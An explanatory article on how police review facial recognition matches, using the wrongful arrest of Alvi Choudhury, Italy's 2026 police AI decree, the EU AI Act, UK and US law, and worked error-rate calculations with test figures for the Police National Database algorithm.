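# Human review of police facial recognition results and the meaning of "sufficient reliability"

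## What an officer checks when reviewing a facial recognition result

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown face with photographs of known people and picks out the closest matches. Police use it to identify a suspect on CCTV or find wanted people in a crowd. The software makes mistakes, so under UK police guidance, officers and trained staff should look at a result themselves before anyone acts on it.

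That check failed in January 2026, when Hampshire Constabulary officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton. They arrested him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, which is 80 or 100 miles away, depending on the account, and where he had never been. Thames Valley Police had requested the arrest after a facial recognition search matched a CCTV still of the burglar with a 2021 custody photograph of Choudhury. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. The officers still took him in, and police held him for almost ten hours before releasing him at 2am.

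Thames Valley Police said that Choudhury's arrest rested on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" that he matched the man on CCTV. In *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, White quotes the same statement as saying that the technology supplied intelligence but "did not determine the arrest". Yet the force also wrote to Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026). Wilding finds the force's reasoning confusing, but both statements can be true because the software suggested the wrong man and the officers then judged him to be a match.

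Choudhury told Wilding and Booth that the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him already knew he was the wrong man from looking at the footage and his picture. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould (2026), says they realised it when they saw him. If a picture was enough to rule him out, a careful reviewer could have done so before the arrest, but if the officers had to see him in person, perhaps the photographs were never good enough to decide the question. Both versions come from Choudhury's side of a legal dispute. He is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Thames Valley Police has apologised for the distress and denies that the arrest was unlawful.

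### How a retrospective search works

The search that led to Choudhury was retrospective, meaning police ran it after the event using a stored image. A retrospective search begins when an officer has footage of an unidentified person. The footage may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell or social media. The officer sends a still from it, called the probe image, to a colleague trained in the system.

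The software first finds the face in the picture. It then measures the features and turns them into a template, which POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, describes as a numerical representation of the face. The software compares this template with templates of the faces in the gallery, the set of photographs of people whose names the police already have.

For most British searches, the gallery is the Police National Database, which police forces across the country share. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it holds about 19 million searchable custody images, and forces run around 25,000 searches on it each month. A custody image shows that police once detained someone, but it doesn't show that the person committed a crime. Choudhury was in the gallery because Portsmouth police had arrested him in 2021 after a night out on which he says he was attacked.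 They released him without charge but kept his photograph. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), an American scientific review, notes that a person who is not in a gallery cannot be falsely matched to an image in it. Choudhury's second arrest was therefore possible only because the first had put his photograph in the gallery.

For each comparison, the software calculates a similarity score, commonly a number between 0 and 1. The score measures how alike the two faces are, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the pictures show the same person. Two different people can look very alike. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm behind the Police National Database, made by the German company Cognitec, on volunteers who included a pair of identical twins. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that the scores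 between the twins fell within the range typical of two photographs of one person. Scores from different products are not directly comparable, because each algorithm has its own scale.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. In the laboratory's test, with a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people in the gallery and reported nobody in searches for people who were not in it. With a threshold of 0.7, it found the right person 99.8% of the time, but it reported at least one stranger in almost a third of searches for people who were not in the gallery. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the test gallery had about 180,000 images, roughly a hundredth the size of the real one.

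The threshold determines how many wrong faces reach a human reviewer. British police chiefs raised it in 2024 because the algorithm made more false matches for women, young people and ethnic minorities. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found that the change cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs soon lowered it again. According to Wilding, the chiefs argued in part that human operators would make the final decisions anyway.

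The search produces a candidate list, which ranks the gallery images by score. The laboratory allowed for up to 200 candidates per search, though it notes that lists in real use may be shorter. Even a low-ranked candidate can be arrested. South Wales Police paid damages for wrongful arrest to a man who had ranked 32nd on the list in his case.

The reviewer then compares the probe image with the candidates and accepts or rejects a match. It may well be that none of the candidates is the person in the probe image. If the reviewer accepts a match, it goes to the investigator, the officer who works the case. Under the Home Office's procedure, the investigator looks at the images again and weighs them with everything else in the file. There should therefore be two separate checks. Thames Valley's statement concerns the second, by investigating officers who knew that a person or a system had already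 picked out Choudhury. None of the published accounts by Gould, White, or Wilding and Booth gives his similarity score or his place on the candidate list.

### How live use differs

Live facial recognition makes the same kind of comparison, but with faces filmed as people walk past a camera, often on a police van. The software checks each face against a watchlist of people whom the police or the courts want to find. When it reports a possible match, a nearby officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) also describes a third form, a phone app that officers can use to check the identity of someone who cannot or will not give a name.

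In both of these cases the person is present, so the officer can look at their face, ask a question, or see a bank card. A retrospective reviewer works from two photographs, possibly taken years apart, and may be far from the person in either of them. If the reviewer makes a mistake, there may be no chance to notice it until the police interview.

The galleries also differ in size. The guide's error figures for live use assume a watchlist of 10,000 images, while the national database holds 19 million. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. That is a good record, but we can infer very little from it about how often a retrospective search of a gallery almost two thousand times larger will return a stranger who closely resembles the person sought.

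### Authorising, reviewing and corroborating

People do at least three different things in the facial recognition process, and doing one of them well does not make up for neglecting another. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that there is "human involvement in every step of the process", which may be true but does not show that people do each task well.

Authorising a search means deciding whether the police should use the technology at all for a given purpose. In live use, for example, under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance, an authorising officer approves the criteria for who goes on the list. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asked whether some uses should need approval at a higher level. Such approval can stop a needless or intrusive search, but it cannot catch a mistaken identity because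 it comes before the search produces a result.

Reviewing the result means comparing the faces. The only question is whether these two images show the same person.

Corroboration means finding evidence, such as stolen goods in the person's flat or a fingerprint on the window, that links the person to the offence and does not come from the facial recognition result. The Home Office classes search results as intelligence, not evidence, and says that users must always look for corroboration before they take a decision. A second officer's opinion of the same two photographs is not corroboration, because both officers can make the same mistake, and they are more likely to if the second knows what the first thought.

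Gould's complaint about the Choudhury case shows how easily these acts are confused. Gould lists four warning signs that the police ignored. Two concern the pictures: the custody photograph was more than four years old, and the officers seem to have noticed only that both men were of Asian appearance. The other two, the distance between Southampton and Milton Keynes and Choudhury's lack of any conviction, are reasons for an investigator to doubt the lead, but they have nothing to do with his face. Giving them to the reviewer as aids to comparison would be risky, because a candidate who lived near the burglary and had a record would then seem to look more like the burglar.

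Thames Valley's statement bases the arrest on the visual assessment and mentions no other evidence against Choudhury. If there was none, the force treated a review as corroboration. HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined retrospective searches in 2026. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that a possible match needs corroboration. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* adds that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. A match does not meet it, and an investigator who thinks it does has no reason to look for other evidence.

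A live facial recognition match is also not enough on its own for an arrest. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the officer must still have reasonable grounds for believing that the person committed an offence, as well as a justification for the arrest.

### Why a false match looks like the offender

A search can produce a false positive, which is a reported match between images of two different people, or a false negative, which is a failure to report a match when the person is in the gallery. Reviewers can make both errors too, by accepting a match to the wrong person or rejecting a match to the right one. A lower threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, so the reviewer has more false matches to catch.

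A false negative may let an offender go free, while a false positive harms someone who happened to be in the gallery and does no harm to the person in the probe image. The Home Office says that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches, a figure that covers only searches in which that person is in the gallery. If the Milton Keynes burglar had never had a custody photograph taken, every candidate on the list was innocent and the 99% figure does not apply.

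The false positives that reach a reviewer are also harder to spot than a photograph pulled from the wrong file, which might show someone of an obviously different age or sex. A facial recognition search goes through the whole gallery for the faces most similar to the probe image, so its wrong answers are the strangers who look most like the offender.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that only one photograph in a million shows somebody who could pass for the burglar in a CCTV still. An officer who came across such a person by chance would have good reason for suspicion. But a gallery of 19 million images would hold about 19 such photographs, and the software is designed to put them at the top of the candidate list, so the officer should expect to see a strong resemblance there.

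Broad resemblance is the weakest evidence of a correct match. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, when the person in the probe image was not in the gallery, most of the candidates returned belonged to the same demographic category as that person. Noting that both men are young and South Asian therefore does little to show that they are the same man. False positives are also much more common for some groups. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Asian people who were not in the gallery produced a false positive 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.04% for white people. It is uncertain whether this played a part in Choudhury's arrest. Biometric Update reports that the inspectorate could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

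Choudhury told Wilding and Booth that the burglar looked about 18, had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and shared little with him except curly hair. If he is right, the two men were not close lookalikes, and the officers failed at an easy comparison. But the officers had a photograph from 2021, when Choudhury was about 21, and a burglar who looks 18 may resemble him at that age much more than at 26. If so, the likeness was real, and it should have counted in Choudhury's favour once somebody checked the photograph's date.

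The published facts do not show which of these happened, and the remedies would differ. Careless officers need supervision, but if careful people also accept false matches at a high rate, telling them to look harder will not help much. So it matters a great deal whether a reviewer can detect a false match at all when a computer has already selected the two faces for their likeness. The standard for accepting a match matters just as much, including how sure the reviewer must be and which features must support the decision. In its statement, Thames Valley Police said that its officers judged the two faces to be the same man's, but it did not say how close a likeness they required.

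## What the law requires of the reviewer and what it leaves undefined

The force was free to leave that out because no British statute sets a standard for comparing the faces. Italy's government went further in 2026 by writing human review of AI results into a decree on policing. Lawyers and campaigners examined the draft before it became law, and most of the gaps they found concern the reviewer.

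The decree adapts Italian law to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The cabinet approved a first version on 10 June 2026 and sent it to Parliament two weeks later as Atto del Governo 418. Gli Stati Generali's *Approvato il decreto legge sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) explains that Parliament could only give a non-binding opinion. After objections from the national data protection authority, the European Commission and the opposition, the cabinet approved a revised version on 4 August. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026), the revised version became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September and took effect on 30 September. The July hearings concerned the June draft (Camera dei deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026), so the objections have to be read against that draft's wording.

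### Qualified review by staff each force chooses

Article 3(4) of the draft covers every AI system the police use, including facial recognition. It requires "adequate forms" of "qualified human review" before officers use an automated result in any act or measure that affects a person's legal position. Each force's internal procedures identify the reviewers, who must document their review so that others can trace it.

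The draft defines fifteen terms, including "output" and "untargeted scraping", but not "review" or "qualified". It doesn't specify what the reviewer must look at, how sure the reviewer must be, or what should happen if the pictures are too poor to decide. Article 3(5) requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be effective and staff to have the necessary skills and training. Article 6 requires police courses to cover the limits, biases and errors of AI, with particular attention to biometric recognition, and to teach officers to interpret results critically. An officer could learn from such a course that false matches happen and still be unable to spot one, and the draft doesn't require a test of that ability.

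The arrest of Alvi Choudhury, who was the wrong man, would probably have complied with Article 3(4). Officers looked at the two pictures before the arrest, and a force could easily name such officers in its procedures and record their verdict.

The law also leaves unclear when the duty begins. An arrest plainly affects someone's legal position, but looking up a candidate's address or questioning the neighbours may not. An investigator could therefore spend days building a case around a candidate before the match is reviewed, and by then would have a reason to want it to be right.

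The government's explanatory report, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), presents Article 3 as the general philosophy of police AI rather than a technical standard: people stay at the centre, the software has a subsidiary role, and officers remain responsible for what they do with it. Libero Quotidiano's *Riconoscimento facciale", più poteri alla Polizia. Pd in tilt* quotes the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, defending the plans in similar terms. He said that AI is a support tool and "not an automated policeman", and that final decisions always belong to a human being. The draft also states twice that it creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act. That explains much of its vagueness, since a test for reviewers could add such a duty.

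The draft sets no test for face comparison, either in Article 3 or in its separate chapter on biometric systems. Leaving the details to each force is defensible in Article 3, which applies to many kinds of software that no single test would suit, but the biometric chapter could have included a test for face comparison.

Antigone, an Italian association that campaigns for rights in the penal system, objected to the choice of reviewer. Stefano Bocconetti and Patrizio Gonnella argue in its submission to Parliament, *Atto del Governo n.418*, that staff picked by internal procedures are not enough, because the person in the loop never has the information needed to contest an automated choice. They would give the review to a panel that includes professors of law, computing and philosophy and members of digital rights groups.

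Their diagnosis only partly fits facial recognition. They blame the opacity of systems built on large language models, but a face search does not depend on one, and a reviewer can compare two photographs without knowing how the software reached its answer. The proposed panel is also a doubtful remedy. None of those professions trains people to compare faces, and a panel of professors could not review results at the pace of police work. The panel would, however, have no stake in the investigation, while the draft does nothing to ensure that the force's own staff have none.

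### Who answers for a retrospective search

Article 10 deals with retrospective searches. Under the June draft, cameras at places or events with public order needs, such as football grounds, would record facial biometric data from everyone who entered. The system would store these data for seven days, together with the name and seat number from each ticket. If someone then committed an offence, the police could compare the suspect's face with this gallery. Unlike the British national database, which holds people whom police once detained, the gallery would include anyone who had gone to the match.

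Article 10(2) places each search under the "direct and exclusive responsibility" of one officer. Where the police are managing public order, this is a public security officer designated by the questore, the provincial head of police. In other cases it is the officer investigating the offence. The article neither requires this officer to compare the faces nor forbids it, and Article 3(4) lets the force choose its reviewers. The same person could therefore request the search, accept the match and act on it. Whether an independent reviewer would be more accurate is an empirical question, but the draft lets each force decide whether to use one.

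Critics focused on the lack of outside approval. La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale, il decreto ai raggi X* (2026) complained that the questore designates the person who authorises the search, when the police are the ones who need checking. Gialuz (2026), a professor of criminal procedure at the University of Genoa, made the same objection on legal grounds at a parliamentary hearing on 23 July. The draft had no procedure for the authorisation that Article 26(10) of the AI Act requires when police run a retrospective search aimed at a person suspected or convicted of an offence. Police must request this authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, from either a judicial authority or an administrative one whose decision is binding and open to review by a court.

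The AI Act makes an exception for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, if it rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The draft seems to rely on this exception, but it speaks of identifying people who are "already" suspected. Gialuz thinks this is a different situation. In his example of the exception, a camera has filmed a crime and the police do not know who the person in the footage is. He reads the draft as covering a later stage, when witnesses or intercepted calls have already led the police to a particular person and the search is meant to strengthen the case. If he is right, the exception does not apply and the police need authorisation.

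The wording allows either meaning. An unidentified man filmed throwing a flare is in a sense already a suspect, and the stated purpose of the search is identification, an odd word to use if the police already know the person's name. Gialuz himself calls the paragraph badly written. The ambiguity matters to the reviewer as well as to the judge. If the offender is unidentified, the reviewer has to decide whether the software has found the right person or only the closest lookalike. The reviewer of a search for a named suspect has to decide whether that suspect was there at all, and a false match places someone the police already distrust at the scene of the crime.

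In August the government made some concessions. According to Fanpage.it's *Riconoscimento facciale per la Polizia, ok dal cdm alle nuove regole sull’IA*, police who search recorded video must now ask a public prosecutor for approval within 24 hours. If the prosecutor refuses, they must stop and destroy the biometric material, unless it is direct evidence of the offence. Cameras can still record faces in a crowd, but police may analyse them only after an offence and only to check whether a specific suspect was present. This is close to the later stage of the investigation that Gialuz described.

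The change does not fully meet Gialuz's objection. He had asked for a judge because the EU's Court of Justice wants serious intrusions on privacy to be approved by an authority that takes no part in the investigation, and an Italian prosecutor directs it. For the person whose face has come up, the change may matter less than it seems. A prosecutor who approves a search after the fact may well see the result, but is asked to decide whether the police were entitled to search, not to compare the faces.

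### A reliability minimum for live searches only

A comparison of two paragraphs about later regulations shows the most telling gap. Article 9(5) of the draft, on live facial recognition, instructs the interior minister, together with the justice minister, to issue a decree setting "minimum technical requirements of reliability and accuracy". The decree must also specify how to monitor the systems' performance, including bias, and what accuracy results the police must attach to requests for authorisation.

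Article 10(11) calls for a similar decree on retrospective searches, but its list of required contents is shorter. The interior minister must specify how the system processes and stores the faces of people entering a place or event, what security measures protect the data, and what the AI Act requires of the ministry. The list does not include reliability, accuracy or bias. The explanatory report describes both lists but doesn't explain why they differ.

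"Sufficient reliability" is therefore only a convenient name for the standard a reviewer would need. The phrase does not appear in the draft's articles on police use. The closest wording outside Article 9 is in Article 3(2), which makes "operational reliability" a goal for people who research and develop police AI.

Perhaps the drafters thought live use was more dangerous. The AI Act bans police from using it except in listed cases, so a national law that permits it needs more justification. But the priorities look wrong for preventing mistaken identity, because a retrospective reviewer cannot question the person, as an officer can after a live alert, and so depends more on the quality of the software's suggestions.

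The AI Act's duties, which Article 10(11) refers to, do not define "sufficient reliability". The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their makers to state that level in the instructions for use, but it gives no figure. Even the minimum accuracy promised for live systems would apply only to the software, so it might limit how often an officer sees a wrong face but not how often the officer accepts it.

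The June draft gave the interior minister three months from the decree's entry into force to issue the rules on retrospective searches. If the final text kept that limit, the rules are due by the end of December 2026. The minister could still add an accuracy requirement, though the draft would not oblige him to. Neither Studio Cataldi nor Fanpage.it mentions such a requirement in the adopted decree. LSDI's *Decreto IA in vigore* (2026) reports that the adopted decree kept the duty of qualified and documented human verification.

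### Two people, with an exemption for the police

The EU's AI Act has a more concrete rule about reviewers than anything in the Italian draft. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system understand its limits, can override it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer against one's own evidence. For systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, Article 14(5) adds that nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

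The same paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the exemption can cover authorities that have the power to arrest someone over a wrong match. Recital 73, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, says the rule is needed because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. It justifies the exemption only by the "specificities" of those areas.

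Gialuz criticised the Italian draft for leaving out a mandatory check by at least two independent operators, which he said recital 73 called for. He cited the jurist Ernestina Sacchetto, who argues that a double check reduces errors and weakens the biases that might sway a single operator. But Gialuz asks for more than the recital does. The recital requires two people to check separately, but both can come from the same organisation and one can be the person who runs the system. An investigator and a colleague in the same office would therefore qualify. The recital also suggests that automatically logging the two checks could be enough, but a log of two names would not show whether the second person knew the first one's answer.

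The omission may matter less in law than Gialuz suggests. The exemption applies only where EU or national law treats the two-person rule as disproportionate, and the Italian draft decree contains no such finding. It also requires oversight of high-risk systems to comply with all of Article 14, which includes the two-person rule. The natural reading is that Italy has not used the exemption and that its police will need two reviewers. A force might reply that Article 3(4) requires only "adequate" review by whomever it appoints, and that this amounts to a finding that the two-person rule is disproportionate. The decree could have settled the point by stating whether the exemption applies.

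The dispute is largely theoretical for now because the EU has postponed the rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but In Terris' *Competenze e governance dell'IA* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, moved the date for biometric and other stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Article 3(5) of the Italian draft refers directly to Article 14 but does not appear to bring it forward, because the draft disclaims any duty beyond the AI Act, and the Act does not impose these duties until December 2027.

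Existing systems might have had longer to comply even with the Italian rules. Bocconetti and Gonnella point out that Article 21 of the draft gave the police a year to bring systems they already used or had ordered into line with Articles 3 to 6, including the duty of human review in Article 3. They also found it unclear whether the biometric rules in Articles 7 to 10 would apply at once or after the same delay.

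The decree's new criminal offence of failing to adopt human oversight measures would rarely apply to a police force that neglects the review. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the final text punishes professional users of high-risk AI only if they intentionally omit oversight and thereby endanger life, safety or the security of the state. The June draft had also covered gross negligence. A wrongful arrest takes away a person's liberty but does not usually put their life or physical safety at risk.

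Civil claims look more promising. According to Studio Cataldi, someone harmed by an AI system can ask a judge to order the disclosure of documents about its human supervision. If the claimant proves a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the other side proves otherwise. But proving a breach will be hard while the main duties are postponed, and it may stay hard afterwards if nobody can say what a proper review consists of.

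### How much "solely" excludes

Article 10(9) adds what looks like the draft's strongest safeguard. It forbids any decision with adverse legal effects on a person if the decision is based "solely" on facial recognition results. The government took this ban from Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which applies it to all retrospective searches by law enforcement.

The law certainly rules out an arrest that follows automatically from a search result, but police forces rarely claim to work like that. More realistically, an officer looks at the two pictures, agrees with the software and makes an arrest with no other evidence. One could argue that this decision does not rest solely on the software, because it also rests on the officer's judgement. Thames Valley Police made a similar argument when it said that facial recognition had not determined Choudhury's arrest. One could also argue that the officer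 has only given an opinion on the software's result, and that the arrest has no other basis.

The stricter reading makes better sense of the AI Act, though the Act doesn't state it explicitly. Article 14 already requires human oversight, so the ban in Article 26(10) would add nothing if a glance by a human could satisfy it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, on credit scoring under the EU's general data protection law, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when accepting or refusing a customer. European judges may therefore disregard the involvement of a person who merely passes on a machine's output. But the court was interpreting a rule about decisions taken without real human involvement, whereas Article 26(10) concerns decisions based solely on the search result.

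Even on the stricter reading, the ban is easy to get round. Bocconetti and Gonnella object that the police need only add some other element to the match, however insignificant, and the match can still decide the case.

Suppose, for example, that 30,000 people enter a football ground and someone in a 5,000-seat stand throws a flare. The software matches the thrower to a spectator, and ticket records confirm that this spectator was in the ground. But everyone in the image gallery was in the ground, so the records cannot help distinguish the thrower from a lookalike. A ticket for the right stand would be stronger evidence, but if lookalikes are spread evenly around the ground, one in six wrongly matched spectators would still have one.

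Article 10(2) weakens the ban further. It allows a search only when the police already suspect someone on the basis of footage and other objective elements, so the file always contains something besides the search result. If any such material is enough to satisfy the ban, the ban never applies. The footage may clearly show a man throwing a flare, but when the police do not know his name, only the match connects the footage to a particular spectator. Evidence that the offence took place should not count as evidence of who committed it, but the draft does not distinguish between the two.

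The ban also covers only decisions with adverse legal effects. An arrest or a charge would qualify, but it is much less clear that surveillance or a visit from detectives would. Bocconetti and Gonnella warn that a wrong match can lead police to investigate an uninvolved person, and this can happen before anyone makes a decision the ban covers.

They propose forbidding the police to give a match decisive weight without independent corroboration. This is a much better test than "solely", because it depends on where the other evidence came from. A ticket for the ground would fail the test, since everyone in the gallery had one. So would an identification by a witness who was shown the spectator's picture because the search returned it. The software selected him because he looks like the thrower, and an honest witness may pick him for the same reason.

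### British and American approaches

In the leading British judgment on police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal was more sceptical of human checks than the Italian government was. In August 2020 it ruled largely in favour of Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The court found that the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

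The force had pointed out that nobody would be stopped unless an officer had first checked the match. The court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software. It said that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others, and referred to the warning judges give juries about mistaken identification by witnesses.

Bridges is a useful answer to anyone who treats the presence of a reviewer as proof that a system is safe, but it has limits. The case concerned live facial recognition, and the remark about human error formed part of a ruling on equality law. The court did not find that the software was biased or explain how a good review should work. Its complaint about discretion might well apply to a law that lets each force pick its own reviewers, but the judges did not have to decide that.

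The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which covers automated decisions in general, has since defined a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A glance at the screen would presumably not be meaningful. But the test concerns the officer's part in the decision, so a careful officer with no other evidence would pass it. British police still have only the Home Office's instruction to treat a match as intelligence to guide them on corroboration.

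Several American states have laws equivalent to that instruction. In Virginia, police may not use a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, the legal ground they need for an arrest or search warrant. A defendant may still use a match as evidence of innocence. Maryland allows a match to contribute to probable cause only if additional, "independently obtained" evidence supports it. Detroit police accepted related limits when they settled a wrongful arrest case in 2024.

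These rules treat a match as a lead, which reduces the harm from a bad review because an officer who accepts the wrong face still has to find other evidence before an arrest. Maryland's wording also closes much of the gap left by "solely". But the quality of the review still matters, because an investigator with a convincing lead will look for evidence against that person, and a poor lead wastes time and draws attention away from the real offender.

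Virginia, unusually, also sets a numerical standard. Its police may use only software that has found the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, and that performs similarly across demographic groups. This is far more definite than "adequate" or "appropriate", but the 98%, like the Home Office's 99%, covers only searches for people who are in the gallery, and it does not apply to the reviewer.

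## Deciding what counts as a reliable result

Virginia's 98% figure describes how software performs in a laboratory, but an investigator who has just received a candidate's name needs to know how likely that candidate is to be the offender. Police forces and suppliers often quote the laboratory figure as if it gave that likelihood.

"Reliable" can describe four things here. An algorithm is reliable if it makes few errors in tests with known answers. A search is reliable if it returns the offender when the gallery contains them, and nobody when it doesn't. A reported match is reliable if the two photographs probably show the same person. A reviewed match is reliable if reviewers who accept such matches are usually right.

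A good result on one measure of reliability does not guarantee a good result on another. A very accurate algorithm will still return strangers if the gallery is big enough. Even if searches rarely return strangers, every face they return will be a stranger's if the police search only for people whose photographs they don't have. A reviewer who rejects most false matches can still accept more wrong faces than right ones if nearly all the candidates are wrong.

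The British government has not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications, even for live facial recognition, according to the Home Office's *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament.

### From one comparison to a whole gallery

The most basic error rate concerns a single pair of photographs:

False match rate = comparisons of two different people that score above the threshold ÷ all comparisons of two different people

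A search compares the probe image with every photograph in the gallery, so a tiny chance of error gets millions of opportunities. Testers therefore also count errors per search. They separate searches for people who are in the gallery from searches for people who are not, because different things can go wrong:

False positive identification rate = searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery

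False negative identification rate = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

Some reports give the true positive identification rate instead, which is 100% minus the false negative identification rate. The Home Office's "over 99%" is one such rate.

Suppose that a gallery holds photographs of 10 million people and that the false match rate is one in a million. The expected number of false candidates is the size of the gallery multiplied by the rate:

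10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the offender is in the gallery and the software finds the right photograph, the list has about eleven names, and a candidate picked at random has about a 9% chance of being the offender. If the offender is not in the gallery, the list has about ten names, all of them wrong. An officer can't tell from the list which case applies. If there is an even chance that the offender is in the gallery, a random candidate's chance of being the offender falls to about 5%. An algorithm that wrongly matches only one pair in a million can therefore produce matches that are wrong about 95% of the time.

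The example simplifies a good deal. Everyone in the gallery has one photograph, the software lists everyone above the threshold, and it never misses the offender. One in a million also has to be the right average for this particular probe image, though a blurred face may resemble far more people than a sharp one. If we assume in addition that each comparison is independent of the others, we can calculate the chance of at least one false candidate:

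1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 = 99.995%

False matches cluster around certain faces. A man with common features may have fifty lookalikes in the gallery, while a man with an unusual face may have none, so real searches return no matches more often than this formula predicts. The average of ten is the same whether or not false matches are independent.

If a reviewer accepts 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones (rates invented for the arithmetic), then from a list of one true and ten false candidates they will accept, on average, 0.9 true matches and two false ones. An accepted match therefore has about a 31% chance of being right. That is much better than the 9% chance before review, but it is no basis for an arrest. If the offender was not in the gallery, the reviewer will still accept two innocent people on average.

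### Which total to divide by

Errors can look rare or common depending on whether the police divide them by faces scanned or by alerts. Western Australia's police tested live facial recognition from June to October 2026. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* discusses interim results in which the cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the eight errors divided by the number of scans. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.8%.

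According to the final figures in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the trial scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which nine were incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of all faces scanned, and says that it reflects "a high level of system accuracy". The nine errors were 3.1% of the alerts.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The chance of a false alert was about one in 153,000 per scan, which is useful to somebody deciding whether to walk past the van. Once an officer has received an alert, the chance that it is wrong was about one in 32, and only this figure helps the officer decide whether to stop someone.

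The officer's figure also depends on what share of the people scanned are wanted. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, far fewer per face than in the trial as a whole. If the software made false alerts there at its usual rate per scan, one or two of the 15 would have been wrong, or about one in ten. False alerts would have made up more of the total because a smaller share of the crowd was wanted, even though the software performed no worse.

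London's figures show how much the choice of denominator affects comparisons between forces. POST gives the Metropolitan Police's false positive rate as 0.0003% per scan, about half of Western Australia's. The force's false alerts made up 0.5% of all its alerts (ten of 2,077), about a sixth of Western Australia's share. Neither rate measures how often the cameras miss wanted people. To measure that, the police would have to put volunteers on the watchlist and send them past the cameras.

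Dividing the number of false matches by the number of comparisons would make almost any retrospective system look excellent. British police forces run 25,000 searches a month against 19 million images, which makes 475 billion comparisons. If each search returned ten wrong people, the police could truthfully report an error rate of about 0.00005%.

### How the national database's algorithm performed

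The National Physical Laboratory counted errors per search when it tested the Police National Database's algorithm. It used photographs of 401 volunteers that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. The volunteers were recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets, and their photographs included custody-style portraits, phone pictures and selfies. The gallery consisted mainly of Metropolitan Police custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

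The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own portrait in the gallery and 3,914 with it removed. With no threshold, the right person came top in all but three of the 3,513. But software without a threshold returns the closest faces it can find even when none is right, so the laboratory also measured the effect of different thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person found, if in gallery | Stranger returned, if person not in gallery | Same, Black subjects | Same, Asian subjects | Same, white subjects |
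|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At 0.8, the gap in false positive identification rates between white people and the other two groups was statistically significant, but the gap between Black and Asian people was not. The 5.5% rate for Black people combines very different rates for Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%). The exact ratio between groups is uncertain because the rate for white people is based on very few errors, and its standard error is as large as the rate.

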